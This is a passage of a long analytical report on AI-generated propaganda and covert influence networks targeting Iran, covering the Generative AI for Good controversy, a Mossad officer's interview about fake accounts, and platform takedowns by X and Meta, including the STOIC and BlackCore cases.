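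Iranian women also spoke at the New York event showing their own faces. In *Voices of Iranian Women and Other Reflections from CSW70*, DuCharme recalled one who described being shot in the eye at a protest in 2022. The woman's testimony cannot confirm Maral's, but it shows that the organisers did not need to invent Iranian victims.

### What the critics alleged

The Canary, a left-wing British site, published its attack on Generative AI for Good on 22 April. In the passages that later commentators quoted, it argued that the company was making deepfakes to help the war on Iran, citing the backgrounds and opinions of the staff, including a marketing manager who had served in an Israeli military unit that the site called the "Psychotechnical Headquarter". It also argued that Israel had used false allegations of rape on 7 October to justify the destruction of Gaza. It is wrong to treat the allegations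 as false in general. Some stories from that day proved unfounded, but in March 2024 the UN's envoy on sexual violence in conflict found reasonable grounds to believe that rape and gang rape had taken place.

The Palestinian outlet Quds News Network made the fullest case in *How Israeli AI and Social Media Networks Fuel a Global Deepfake Misinformation*. The article began with the eight women and then moved to Generative AI for Good, although it conceded that the company might not have been behind that story. It misspelled Yakoby's name and made the connection look closer than it was by describing the American activist as Israeli. Al Jazeera covered the subject on 24 April.

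Quds reported that the company had worked with Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs, the Anti-Defamation League, and networks associated with Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. These reported ties are reasons to ask who paid for a film and who chose its subject, but they do not show that a government directed the Iranian testimony. Quds did not claim to have a document or an inside source showing that one did.

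Quds also went from saying that nobody could independently check the testimonies to calling the survivors "entirely imagined women". An unconfirmed account may be true, partly true or invented, and Quds offered no evidence that these were invented, such as an actor, a script or a copied story.

Quds treated the founder's writing unfairly in one respect. It quoted Mlamdovsky Somech asking what would happen if someone could rewrite history "at the touch of a button", as if the founder found the idea attractive. In the original article in *Generative AI*, Mlamdovsky Somech used the question and a line from George Orwell's *1984* to introduce a warning about disinformation. But in the same article, the founder also described generative AI as "both a shield and a sword for Israel" and wanted Israel to use it to "generate positive narratives", so the critics were right that the founder saw the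 technology as useful to the country in a struggle over public opinion.

The company is not known to have answered the April charges. When the Iranian film came out in March, Mlamdovsky Somech defended the method in general terms, as a way for survivors to speak without showing their faces. That defence did not cover how the company chose the witnesses or checked what they told it.

### The IBTimes UK article

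IBTimes UK covered both subjects in *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims*. The full headline includes the claim that the project was using AI to "Manufacture Support for Regime Change". But almost all of the article is about PRISONBREAK and the Pahlavi campaign, both of which had been public since October 2025.

The headline closely follows an X post by Abier Khatib that IBTimes UK embedded in the article. On 21 April Khatib wrote that an "Israeli-linked project" called Generative AI for Good made AI portrayals of Iranian "victims" to stir up support for regime change. Khatib's quotation marks around "victims" implied doubt, while the headline uses the word "fake". IBTimes UK never mentions the company in its own text, and it doesn't present evidence that the women are invented or ask for a response.

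The article also embeds a second post, in which the American commentator Owen Shroyer asked why "they all have the exact same head shot" without naming the people he meant. The remark fits the matching portraits in Yakoby's collage better than the company's films. If Shroyer meant those portraits, the article illustrates a report about one Israeli-linked network with posts about two other controversies.

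A reader could easily conclude that Citizen Lab had exposed Generative AI for Good. The second paragraph correctly dates Citizen Lab's report, but in the line under the headline Citizen Lab "uncovers" an operation to destabilise Iran "during conflict", and Iran was in a different conflict by the time the article appeared.

IBTimes UK was more careful than several outlets had been in October. It named all three singers the network had imitated and described the Pahlavi campaign as "separate but linked", which is close to what Haaretz reported, but its account of Evin Prison was worse.

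| IBTimes UK's version | What Citizen Lab documented |
|---|---|
| The network posted the deepfake at 11:52. | The 11:52 post was text. The first known post of the video on the network came at 12:05. |
| That was "just minutes" after the bombing began. | The text came 35 minutes after the first strike and the video 48 minutes after it. |
| A second account shared the video at 12:05. | @KarNiloufar's post at 12:05 was the network's first of the video. |
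| The deepfake drew 46,000 views and 3,500 likes. | Those figures belong to a different video, which called on people to go to the prison. |

The first three errors all make it seem more certain that the operators knew of the attack in advance, much as Ynet's "moments after" did in October. IBTimes UK then quoted Citizen Lab's cautious inference that the operation was premeditated, alongside a timeline that seemed to prove it.

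The wrong view count of 46,000 misleads readers about how the deepfake spread, because it makes the network look like the main reason the clip succeeded. IBTimes UK mentions neither the Israeli foreign minister nor the newsrooms that made the clip famous.

The article also attributes the operation to a state more firmly at the end than at the start. It begins by reporting that researchers thought an Israeli government body or contractor "most likely" ran the accounts, which matches the wording of Citizen Lab (2025). It ends by calling PRISONBREAK "one of the first confirmed examples" of a state using such methods against civilians during a war, although it reports nothing that confirms this. Like the October coverage, the article leaves out Citizen Lab's rating for the United States.

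Combining the two stories also made each harder to judge. Evidence about anonymous X accounts does not show whether Maral exists. And anyone who defends Generative AI for Good by noting that it signs its videos may seem to have answered a report about accounts whose operators hid their identities.

### Caitlin Johnstone's three examples

On 28 April, a week after Trump's first post, the Australian commentator Caitlin Johnstone published a column titled *Three Recent Examples of AI Being Used for Empire Propaganda* (2026). TRANSCEND Media Service's copy preserves the original title and date. Consortium News, an American site critical of US foreign policy, republished the column the next day as *Imperial Propaganda Brought to You by AI*. It did not mention PRISONBREAK or Citizen Lab.

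The column's first example is Generative AI for Good, with charges taken from The Canary. The second is a fault in Canva, a graphic design service. Its Magic Layers tool, which separates a flat image into editable parts, changed "cats for Palestine" to "cats for Ukraine". The third is a translation on X by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company. A user had asked in Spanish, "What is your opinion about Israel?" Grok's English version called Israel "a resilient nation with a rich history and vibrant culture" and appealed for empathy and dialogue.

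Johnstone argues that AI already produces messages that favour American and Israeli war aims, and that the billionaires who own the technology depend on good relations with the government. Based on these cases, Johnstone predicts that AI's influence will become harder to notice as the systems improve, and cites a 2017 warning by WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange that AI would manipulate people "totally beneath the level of human perception".

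The two product faults are poor evidence that anyone intended propaganda. Canva's tool did not change "Gaza", according to the Verge report that Johnstone quotes. A company trying to suppress support for Palestinians would be unlikely to overlook that word, or to replace a slogan in a customer's own design, where the customer would see it at once. A tool that redraws text may also replace an unusual phrase with a more common one, and "for Ukraine" has been a common slogan since 2022. But the fault affected one politically sensitive word and apparently not related ones, so a badly designed filter could also be the cause. Canva said it had fixed the problem, but the passage from The Verge doesn't give the cause.

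Grok appears to have answered the question instead of translating it. The English text repeats the question, offers an opinion and then asks for the reader's. That explains the extra sentences, but not why they were flattering. Johnstone reports only this answer, with no comparison. A simple test would be to give Grok the same Spanish question about Iran, Russia and a dozen other countries. If it praised the resilience and rich history of all of them, the answer would be bland and not specifically pro-Israel. Praise for Israel and criticism of Iran would be evidence of bias, but wouldn't show whether the bias came from training data or from instructions.

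A biased translator could influence people even if nobody had planned it, but an argument based on that would need many examples and a measured pattern. The column makes the stronger claim that these are cases of AI "being used to promote propaganda", which requires someone to be using it that way.

Johnstone concedes, "None of these instances look particularly significant or impactful on their own," and calls them too obvious to do much damage. This makes the forecast more reasonable than the headline suggests, but leaves it with little support. Users caught both product faults quickly and complained until someone corrected them, whereas Assange warned about manipulation that nobody notices.

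### "Until proven otherwise"

The avatar company is a better example than the other two because its messages are deliberate. Johnstone argues that such a company "should obviously be considered a deceitful propaganda operation until proven otherwise".

PRISONBREAK and the Pahlavi campaign are good grounds for suspicion, as is an earlier case involving a private Israeli company. In 2024, Meta and OpenAI both said that STOIC, a Tel Aviv firm, was behind much of a network of fake accounts aimed at Americans and Canadians. CyberScoop reported that the firm was believed to be working for the Israeli government.

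The Iranian film also appeared at a useful time for Israel. JNS reported that Israel's ambassador to the UN, Danny Danon, was promoting Iranian women's accounts of repression at Women's Day events and told them, "Your enemy is our enemy." The film's makers had an interest in the message, the founder had written about using AI for Israel's benefit, and viewers could not see the witness's face or any independent check of the account. For these reasons, newsrooms should not present Maral's account as established fact.

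All of this justifies withholding belief, but Johnstone's rule is to assume deceit, which Maral would find very hard to disprove if she is real. The most direct proof would be to show her face and give her name, but the Iranian authorities could then find her or her family. Evidence from Iran is often anonymous because people can die for providing it. In September an Iranian court convicted Sevda Ebrahimi, a 32-year-old video blogger, on charges that included sending foreign-based media a picture of where a missile had landed. The supreme court has since confirmed her death sentence, according to The Korea Times' *Iranian woman blogger sentenced to death after sharing photo* (2026).

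The rule adds to the liar's dividend because the government that makes it dangerous to testify openly benefits when outsiders treat hidden witnesses as liars. Johnstone applies the rule to an Israeli company, but supporters of Israel could use the same reasoning against anonymous witnesses from Gaza. People on Bluesky had already accused Saeed Ismail, a displaced young Palestinian raising money for food, of being an AI creation because of garbled English on a blanket.

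The company also bears some responsibility, because giving a real survivor an artificial face makes her account easier to dismiss, and the confusion over the voice adds to that. A blurred face or a silhouette would have hidden her identity without giving critics a deepfake to cite, though the founder would probably reply that viewers feel less for a silhouette. An independent rights group could interview the witnesses in private, compare their accounts with medical or prison records, and publish what it confirmed. Whether a witness exists is a question of fact, even when the public cannot see the answer, but Johnstone dismisses this middle ground, calling the line between protecting real victims and making fake atrocity propaganda "far too nebulous to be taken seriously".

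A month later, Johnstone (2026) repeated the accusations against Generative AI for Good and attacked *Dreams of Violets* as more "AI atrocity propaganda". The AI-generated film, about the January protests, was due to open at New York's Tribeca festival in June. It may well be propaganda in the sense that it takes a side, but its makers presented it as a dramatised story made with AI. A viewer who knows that is in a different position from someone who takes a fake security-camera video for news.

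### The better example

PRISONBREAK would have supported Johnstone's thesis far better than any of the three examples. The deception was deliberate, and researchers had published the account names and much of their evidence, so readers could have checked the claim. "Cats for Ukraine" is trivial compared with an operation that concerned Israel, Iran and war, and whose gate clip had fooled major newsrooms.

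It would not have proved everything in the column, because Israel's role was unproven and the network's own reach was small. It would also have added little support for the column's claim about American technology billionaires, since nobody has shown that an AI company helped the operators. The gate clip's success depended less on undetectable technology than Assange's warning would suggest, and more on the minister who posted it under his own name.

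## May 2026: a Mossad officer describes fake accounts and AI influencers

On 28 May 2026, the daily Israel Hayom published *Secret Mossad branch revealed* (Ilnai, 2026), an interview with a Mossad officer about covert influence work against Iran. The officer, identified only as O., had founded the Mossad's influence branch and headed it until three months earlier. The article describes the Mossad doing much the same kind of work as PRISONBREAK, though it does not mention that operation or Citizen Lab. At the time, Israel was still not known to have commented on PRISONBREAK.

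### A branch for two countries

Until 2021 the Mossad had only a small psychological warfare division, which mainly targeted individuals. David Barnea, who became the agency's chief that year, created a full branch and chose O. to build it. O., a former agent recruiter, began by meeting advertisers, journalists and political campaigners. He then set up a department to study Iranian public opinion, partly through polls inside the country.

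Some of the early operations aimed to force out officials. In November 2022, during the protests over the compulsory headscarf, Iran International published a photograph of Rostam Ghasemi, a government minister, embracing a bareheaded woman who was not his wife. Ilnai reported that the Mossad had held the picture since 2011 and was behind the leak. Ghasemi resigned within days, officially because of ill health. He reportedly died of cancer a few months later, so the photograph may not have been the only reason he resigned. O. called such leaks "much cheaper and simpler" than assassination.

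The branch's mandate covered only Iran and Lebanon. Ilnai asked whether Israel could use these tools against friendly countries or its own citizens. O. answered that any branch's capabilities could be misused, and that moving operations to a new country would take at least a year of preparation, which is a practical obstacle rather than a legal one.

The Mossad's overall mandate may also grow. *Роман Гофман инициировал масштабные проверки* (2026) ("Roman Gofman has launched large-scale reviews"), published in June on the Russian-language site NEWSru.co.il, cited a column in the newspaper Maariv about Barnea's successor. It reported that the agency's leaders were discussing a role in countering international campaigns to delegitimise Israel. It did not mention the influence branch, but much of the audience for such campaigns lives in countries friendly to Israel.

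### The "poison machine"

According to Ilnai, the Mossad runs a "poison machine" of fake social media accounts that spread information meant to destabilise Iran's government. The branch also built ties with real influencers, some of them inside Iran, and created others with AI. The article gives no account names, platforms, numbers or sample posts, so readers cannot check the accounts against Citizen Lab's list.

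O. does not mention fake accounts in any of his quoted remarks. Ilnai describes them and quotes an unnamed source who thought every politician would want such a machine. After a passage on the influencers, Ilnai quotes O. as saying that "all of this kept intensifying" in expectation of another military move. O. seems to have accepted Ilnai's description without giving it himself on the record.

Ilnai lists the fake accounts among the tools that the branch prepared for the 2026 war, and writes that the branch accelerated its work after June 2025. The accounts may be older. On 25 April the journalists Nahum Barnea and Ronen Bergman had already written in Yedioth Ahronoth, another Israeli daily, that Israel had built "its own poison machine". They reported that the operation began four years earlier and reached maturity two and a half years earlier (roughly spring 2022 and October 2023). Israel's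 military censor had approved the details. Their article survives in an edited English translation on a blog, pvewood (2026), as *'The Decisive Victory That Never Was'*.

The Jerusalem Post had also reported during the war that AI was a major focus of a large new Mossad department for influence operations. The interview added detail about a capability that Israeli journalists had already disclosed. All three accounts may come from the same small circle of officials, so they may not be independent.

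### The photographs of 13 June 2025

O. was more direct about one operation. In the first hours of the Twelve-Day War, the media received blurred pictures of Mossad agents in Iran with advanced missile systems. "My branch distributed those photos," O. told Ilnai. Israeli journalists had taken the release for self-promotion.

He said many Iranians wanted to be rid of their government but feared it because it had made itself look all-knowing. Pictures of enemy agents operating freely inside the country were meant to weaken that fear. Ynetnews, Ynet's English-language site, later reported that the men in footage broadcast at the time were Iranians whom Israel had trained, not Israeli Mossad fighters.

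Iran's security agencies reacted by arresting hundreds of people as Israeli spies, but the Mossad claims that none of them was its agent. If that is true, the release helped provoke the arrest of hundreds of people who had not worked for the Mossad. It also gave the government more suspects for the televised show trials that O. blamed for keeping Iranians afraid, though the interview does not discuss these consequences.

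### A failed plan and a reason to talk

The interview appeared four days before Mossad director David Barnea was due to step down, when the agency was being criticized for a failed plan. According to Nahum Barnea and Bergman, Israel would kill Iran's leaders from the air, Kurdish fighters would invade from Iraq, and Iranians would fill the streets, spurred on by "influence networks established in Israel". A new leadership would then take over.

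Khamenei died, but the rest did not happen. President Trump stopped the Kurdish invasion, and Iranians stayed at home while bombs fell and the Revolutionary Guards treated anyone outside as a spy. Prime Minister Netanyahu appealed to Iranians again at Nowruz, the Persian New Year, but they still stayed at home, according to Ynetnews.

Israeli accounts differ on what the Mossad promised. Ilnai wrote that David Barnea told Trump to expect the Iranian government's overthrow. O., who was not part of that conversation, doubted that Barnea had promised it would happen during the war. Ynetnews reported that the Mossad's presentation to ministers gave a timeline of one to three years, while The Jerusalem Post's sources recalled several months or perhaps a year.

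O. called the war "a very great success" as a stage on the way to the government's fall. He was sure his branch would make that fall come much faster. Nobody can test that claim, because nobody can observe how long the government would have lasted without the branch.

O. had an obvious interest in making the branch look powerful. The interview itself may have served the branch's constant aim, which he said was to make Iran's rulers look vulnerable. He credited the Mossad with the dismissal of "quite a few senior officials" without naming most of them, so any Iranian official who had recently been dismissed, or whose rival had been, could wonder whether Israel was responsible. His account is therefore better evidence that the branch ran influence operations than that the operations worked.

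Another former senior official, "Aleph", defended the plan on 6 June, telling Israel's Channel 12 that Washington had stopped the war too early, as Tercatin reported in *Iranian regime will fall sooner or later*.

### What it adds to the case against Israel

The table compares PRISONBREAK with the work that Israeli journalists and their sources described.

| | PRISONBREAK | The Mossad's influence work |
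|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 53 on X, posing as ordinary Iranians | Fictitious accounts, number and platforms unknown |
| Use of AI | Fake news footage, caricatures and singers' likenesses | Invented influencers |
| Dates | Most accounts opened in 2023; active from January 2025 | Begun about 2022, mature by late 2023, expanded after June 2025 |
| Message | Revolt | Material to destabilise the government |
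| Audience | Iranians opposed to the government | "Young audiences and Pahlavi supporters" |

The interview strengthens one of the weaker parts of Citizen Lab's argument, that the network resembles other Israeli campaigns. A Mossad branch with fake accounts and AI-made personalities resembles the network much more closely than the recruitment advertisements Citizen Lab had cited, though the resemblance still doesn't establish who ran the network.

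One statement in the article seems to count against the Mossad being behind PRISONBREAK. Ilnai wrote that regime change was not among the Mossad's objectives in the June 2025 war, when PRISONBREAK was already urging Iranians to overthrow their rulers. Similarly, former Israeli intelligence officials said in SpyTalk's *Israelis Offer New Details on Joint Regime-Change Strategy* that the Mossad began plotting a war for regime change soon after the June fighting ended.

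However, an agency can encourage revolt before anyone makes it the goal of a war. Ilnai also wrote that the branch's "gamble" on regime change was already evident in June 2025, and O. presented the photographs as an answer to why Iranians were not rising up. According to Ynetnews, Aharon Haliva, then head of Military Intelligence, was among the commanders who warned that some proposals for regime change, including the Mossad's, were hollow. Haliva left that post in 2024, before PRISONBREAK became active. The statement about objectives is therefore only weak evidence that the Mossad was not behind PRISONBREAK.

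The photographs show that an Israeli influence team could have material ready within hours of a secret attack. This makes it more plausible that PRISONBREAK's operators knew about the Evin strike beforehand, but it does not show that anyone told them. Their picture of the prison gate showed shrubs without leaves, and a team with good warning might have found one with leaves.

Most of the accounts also joined X just before the "poison machine" reportedly matured, which suggests a link. But they were then inactive for a long time, which is odd if the operation was ready. A contractor who bought old accounts would have produced the same pattern.

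### The Mossad, the army or a contractor

Other details in the interview fit different Israeli campaigns better. The source who mentioned "young audiences and Pahlavi supporters" could have been describing the pro-Pahlavi network that Haaretz had exposed. Sarina, the AI-generated presenter of @TelAviv_Tehran, is more like an invented influencer than PRISONBREAK's accounts are, since most of those are faceless.

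PRISONBREAK's work was also careless. The Mossad branch consulted advertising professionals and commissioned polls, so it could presumably have done better, though secret services sometimes produce poor work. A contractor whose staff had to meet a daily publishing quota would explain the crude editing and the office hours at least as well.

The client was not necessarily the Mossad. Israel's air force bombed Evin, so a military unit would likely have known of the plan. The Mossad could have known too, since Ynetnews reported that the agency and the air force had a joint planning group before the June war.

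Private firms have the means to run a network of 53 accounts. In September 2026 Ynet, citing The New York Times, reported that a Tel Aviv company had used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to control a thousand accounts that joined in debate about elections. Ynet's summary does not connect the company to Iran.

American involvement remains possible. SpyTalk's sources said the plan for the 2026 war included influence operations by both the Mossad and the CIA to incite uprisings. But those sources had a motive to share the blame with Washington, and they were describing a later period.

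The interview makes it somewhat more likely that Israel was responsible for PRISONBREAK, but it gives little reason to think that the Mossad's own staff ran the operation rather than a supervised contractor.

### How other outlets used the interview

*Israeli outlet owned by top Trump donor reveals Mossad influence operations* (2026), which News Times reposted from Middle East Monitor, emphasised that Israel Hayom belongs to Miriam Adelson, a major donor to Trump. It covered the fake accounts and AI influencers, then raised the question of whether the Iranian protests of December and January had been organic.

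Ilnai had quoted a source who said that the protests in Tehran's bazaar surprised the Mossad, which "had no connection" to them. The source regretted their timing because they brought on the war before the plan was ready. News Times reported the denial but answered that Israel had already built the means to amplify unrest, which is not evidence that it started the protests.

There is better evidence that Israel encouraged the demonstrations once they had begun than that it started them. Poulson reports in *Uprising Through Deceit* that the Mossad's own Persian account told Iranians in late December, "Go out together in the streets." Poulson also quotes a sentence from the Yedioth article, missing from the version on the pvewood blog, that places Israel's "enormous work" in "the background of the demonstrations". The blog's introduction asserts, without evidence, that the Mossad and the CIA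 instigated the riots, but in the article it introduces, Nahum Barnea and Bergman write that Iranians took to the streets "on their own terms".

Iran International had published the Ghasemi photograph. Its report, *Mossad formed covert unit to speed Islamic Republic's fall*, mentioned leaks to the media but omitted the photograph, the channel's own part in the affair, the fake accounts and the AI influencers. Ilnai did not say whether the channel had known where the photograph came from.

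Two summaries changed the account in smaller ways. The Week, an Indian magazine, credited the interview to Yedioth Ahronoth and attributed Ilnai's description of the fake accounts to O. The Jerusalem Center, an Israeli think tank, mentioned the AI influencers in its digest, *Mossad Official* (2026), but left out the "poison machine".

None of these four articles mentions Citizen Lab. Poulson came closest to making the connection, in a post written before the interview, but linked the Yedioth disclosures to the pro-Pahlavi accounts instead of PRISONBREAK. Citizen Lab had published a list of 53 accounts without naming an agency. Since Ilnai had described an agency but listed no accounts, an obvious next step would have been to ask the Mossad whether it, or a company working for it, had run the ones on Citizen Lab's list.

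### Criticism inside Israel

Israeli critics mostly questioned whether the plan could have worked, not whether Israel should deceive Iranians. Three weeks before the interview, Segal (2026), in *Israeli assessment*, described a severe dispute between the army, which wanted to remove Iran's uranium, and the Mossad, which wanted to bring down Iran's government. In July, Citrinowicz (2026), in *A reckless gamble on Ahmadinejad demands a state inquiry*, called the plan a fantasy. The title refers to reports that the Mossad had hoped to install Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a hardline former president. Both pieces appeared in Israel Hayom, which also published the interview with O.

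Military Intelligence raised the objection most relevant to fake accounts. According to Ynetnews, its analysts warned before the war that Iran would immediately shut down the internet, which would make a revolution much harder to coordinate. Iran had done so in June 2025 and again in January. A shutdown would also prevent people without a connection from seeing the fake accounts' posts.

The Mossad's open campaigns faced the same difficulty. The Intercept (2026) reported that the agency had used Persian accounts on X and Telegram, under its own name and seal, to encourage protests and defections. It judged that the effort had faltered.

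In August Channel 12 reported that Gofman, the new Mossad chief, had removed the heads of the agency's intelligence directorate and its Iran division, both architects of the plan for regime change in Iran. According to Levaton, in *Mossad head reportedly removes 2 senior officials behind failed Iran regime-change plan*, security sources described the moves as part of a wider reorganisation and said both officials would probably stay in other roles. The report did not mention the influence branch or its fake accounts.

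## Takedowns and policy steps up to December 2026

On 30 September 2025, two days before publishing their findings, Fittarelli and colleagues sent X the list of confirmed PRISONBREAK accounts. X had not replied by publication. A web search on 6 December 2026 found no later reply, no announcement that X had suspended the accounts, and no published check of whether they were still online. The search did not cover the network's YouTube, Telegram and Instagram pages, X's rules on AI video, rulings by Meta's Oversight Board, OpenAI's threat reports, or legislation in Europe, North America and Iran. There may be relevant steps in those areas.

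No platform or government is known to have named PRISONBREAK when it removed accounts or changed its rules. The closest parallel came in August 2026, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it had removed fake accounts run from Israel that criticised several governments, including Iran's. No published evidence connects those accounts to PRISONBREAK.

### The notice to X

X had only two days to investigate 53 accounts, so its failure to answer by 2 October does not show that it had decided to leave them alone. The web version of the report, dated 14 October, still says that X had not answered, but the researchers may not have updated that sentence. The accounts were still posting regularly when the researchers wrote the report, but X could have suspended them later without telling Citizen Lab.

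Anyone can look up the 53 names on X, which normally shows one notice for a suspended account and another for an account that no longer exists. This would help to distinguish action by X from a clean-up by the operators, but it would not explain why X acted. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users complained in March 2026 that X was suspending large numbers of accounts for "inauthentic behaviors". Nikita Bier of X confirmed that a bug in a new spam filter had wrongly flagged some accounts for about 12 hours. If PRISONBREAK accounts disappeared that month, the filter might have caught them without anyone at X having read Citizen Lab's list.

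The list sent to X contained the confirmed accounts, so it apparently did not include @TelAviv_Tehran, the account with the AI-generated presenter, which the researchers only suspected was connected. They also did not mention sending X the 70 accounts that seemed to sell reposts and had promoted both the confirmed accounts and @TelAviv_Tehran. X could have acted against those 70 under its existing policies, which cover the "inauthentic use of X engagement features", a phrase that Fittarelli and colleagues quoted to explain what such accounts do.

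The report does not mention notifying other platforms either. Its appendix lists a YouTube channel that carried the fake protest song, a Telegram channel called Womens1404, and @TelAviv_Tehran's Instagram page. Suspending the X accounts would leave all three online.

Earlier in the year, Citizen Lab had asked more of X in a letter about doxxing networks, which are groups of accounts that publish people's private details to intimidate them. Its director, Deibert (2025), urged the company to audit such networks, remove the proven ones together and publicly disclose any that a state had sponsored. Disclosure would matter most for PRISONBREAK too, because a quiet suspension would stop the accounts without telling the public who had opened them.

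X's silence about PRISONBREAK may have been routine, since the company rarely had to explain itself in public. NATO StratCom COE, a strategic communications research centre, tested how well the big platforms resist manipulation and noted that X released no transparency or enforcement updates during the test period. TikTok was the only company to respond directly to the findings and to publish detailed information on covert influence operations. These findings cover only what companies disclose, so X could have removed many fake accounts in that period without reporting it.

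### The Israeli network that Meta removed

Meta publishes far more about the networks it removes. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) mostly covers action taken in the first half of that year. The report describes an operation based in Israel that ran 215 Facebook accounts, four Facebook Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The operation targeted the United States, France, Britain, Australia, Angola, Gabon, Togo and Iran. Its messages aimed at Iran were anti-government.

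The operators set up Facebook Pages and Instagram accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists. Clusters of automated accounts then left AI-written comments suited to each post, to make the main accounts look popular and get the platform to show them to more people. The operators called this method "Mother-Child". Meta concluded that the operation was for hire and probably worked for several clients.

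About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Instagram accounts. Meta did not say how many of these followers were in Iran, and some could have been fake, since the operation also faked comments. The follower count is not directly comparable with the views on PRISONBREAK's most popular videos, which had up to 60,000 each.

Both networks used fake accounts and AI to attack the Iranian government. But PRISONBREAK seems to have been run by people at desks, whereas much of the network on Meta's platforms was automated. Meta reported that the operation was also active on X, but its summary includes no Persian posts and no account names that could be compared with Citizen Lab's list.

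Meta uses GitHub, a site for publishing code and data, to share technical indicators from its investigations. If those indicators include web domains or account names from the Israeli network, researchers could still check them against the PRISONBREAK accounts and their unusual email domain. A match would be much stronger evidence of a link than a similar message.

Meta also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan. It believed that they were probably being stored for later use, when their age would make them look more genuine. PRISONBREAK may have acquired its accounts from a similar stock, since most of them had also been dormant before 2025, but Meta's discovery doesn't show that the operators bought them. The discovery does show that a platform can find such accounts before anyone uses them, so X might have noticed the batch that joined in August 2023.

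### Detecting the behaviour or the video

Meta's investigators identified the use of generative AI in every covert influence network described in the August report. Such use had been far less common a year earlier. Some networks used it only to make profile pictures, while others automated most of their production. Meta found the networks through account behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. Its policy also concerns deception and coordination, regardless of what the accounts post.

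PRISONBREAK came to light in a similar way. The fake video of the prison gate drew attention to the accounts, but their shared behaviour and registration details linked them to one another.

Rules on AI video could have had only a limited effect on the operation. A labelling requirement would give platforms another reason to remove unlabelled AI videos, but people running a covert network would not label their own forgeries, so platforms would still have to recognise them as fake. Such a rule would not have covered the balcony protest videos that the operators made from old recordings.

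If X had labeled the gate clip as doubtful within minutes of the first post, Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar or the newsrooms that used it might have hesitated. But no one publicly questioned the clip until about a day later, well after it had reached the news.

### Iranian networks and Israeli requests

Several other removals targeted accounts that supported Tehran. Late in 2025, Meta took down about 300 accounts and pages from an Iranian network before it had gained a large following, according to The Record. About 41,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram personas, but real users hardly engaged with them. The operation had begun in 2024 on X, where Meta could not remove accounts, and reached Facebook and Instagram the following summer.

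On 27 August 2026, Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* covered a larger case. The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers living in American cities, and about 79,400 accounts followed their meme pages on Instagram. The operators tagged journalists and politicians, much as PRISONBREAK had tagged BBC Persian, and wrote to political figures and news outlets to propose working together. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of the proposals had succeeded.

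Some users thought Meta was doing too little about Iran and accused it of failing to identify "state-sponsored influence". Combs (2026) reported in *Iranian content at centre of potential inquiry by Meta Oversight Board* that in June 2026 these complaints were at the centre of a possible inquiry by the Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Such an inquiry would concern influence by Iran, whereas PRISONBREAK was aimed at Iranians.

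Israel's government asked Meta to remove posts that mourned Ali Khamenei, supported Iran's retaliation or showed where Iranian missiles had landed, according to company records described in *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (Biddle, 2026). In some cases Israel's Office of the State Attorney claimed only that a post broke Meta's rules, not Israeli law. Meta's rules restrict praise for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which the company classes as a dangerous organisation, but not for the Israeli or American armed forces.

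Meta complied with some of the requests, but Biddle could not establish on what grounds. The company did not answer when asked how many it had granted. Its spokesperson Daniel Roberts said that anyone can report content, that Meta judges every report by its own policies, and that it was wrong to imply the requests were improper.

These requests have not been linked to PRISONBREAK, and they went to a different company, but they show that Israel had an established way to get posts removed. Iranians who came across a fake account could report it only as ordinary users, and Citizen Lab's notice to X had no legal force.

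### Why Meta could name STOIC

In one case, Meta itself investigated an Israeli operation that used fake accounts to target Americans and Canadians, and it announced on 29 May 2024 that it had removed the network. The network had 510 Facebook accounts, 11 pages, one group and 32 Instagram accounts, according to Calcalist's *Meta shuts down Israeli network pushing AI-generated propaganda in U.S. and Canada*. Meta identified the Tel Aviv company STOIC as the operator and permanently banned it from its platforms, Ynetnews reported. OpenAI, whose models the operators had used, also named STOIC.

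| | STOIC network, 2024 | PRISONBREAK, 2025 | Israel-based network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main platform | Facebook | X | Instagram |
| Investigator | Meta | Citizen Lab and Clemson University | Meta |
| Data on the accounts | Meta's internal records | Public traces and bulk data on posts | Meta's internal records |
| Target | United States and Canada | Iran | Eight countries, including Iran |
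| Operator named by the investigator | STOIC | None; Israeli agency or contractor most likely | None; individuals in Israel |
| Known result | Accounts removed, company banned | None | Accounts removed |

The clearest difference between the STOIC and PRISONBREAK cases is access to data. Meta could examine the private records behind the STOIC accounts, and its automated systems had already disabled several of those accounts before the investigation began, according to Arab News' *Meta removes over 500 Israeli social media accounts misleading public on Gaza* (2024). Citizen Lab had no access to X's private records.

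OpenAI was a second source for the STOIC findings because it could see how the operators had used its models. A company that makes video generators might be able to do the same for PRISONBREAK by searching its records for the 2023 photograph of the prison gate. But nobody is known to have identified the tool that produced the clip, so it isn't clear which company to ask.

The choice of target may have mattered too. STOIC's network targeted people in two countries friendly to Israel, where Meta has many users, advertisers and regulators. One of them, Canada, complained to the Israeli government. PRISONBREAK's targets lived mainly under a government that is hostile to Israel and blocks X, so X faced little pressure from them or on their behalf. This is a plausible reason for X's inaction, but it remains a guess because X has not explained itself.

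The 2026 removal shows that Meta will act against an Israeli operation whose targets include Iranians, but the same operation also interfered in France and the United States, so it is unclear whether Meta would have acted if Iranians had been the only targets.

It also shows that a platform with good data may still not publicly name those responsible. Meta had its internal records in both 2024 and 2026, but in 2026 it wrote only of links to "individuals based in Israel" and gave no reason. The investigators may have been less certain, or the company may have wanted to avoid a legal dispute. So even if X had investigated PRISONBREAK thoroughly, it might have removed the accounts without publicly naming anyone.

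### BlackCore

Meta did not name the company behind the Israel-based network. In September 2026, Citizen Lab researchers judged that it was probably BlackCore, an Israeli company that sells influence operations.

BlackCore became publicly known through the French municipal elections of 15 and 22 March 2026. That month VIGINUM, the French state agency that watches for foreign digital interference, detected a campaign it called Rokh Solis. Four websites shared technical features, and inauthentic-looking accounts promoted them on TikTok, Instagram, X and Facebook, according to the Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report*, a short English summary. Reuters reported on 13 May that France was investigating BlackCore, and VIGINUM published its findings on 11 June.

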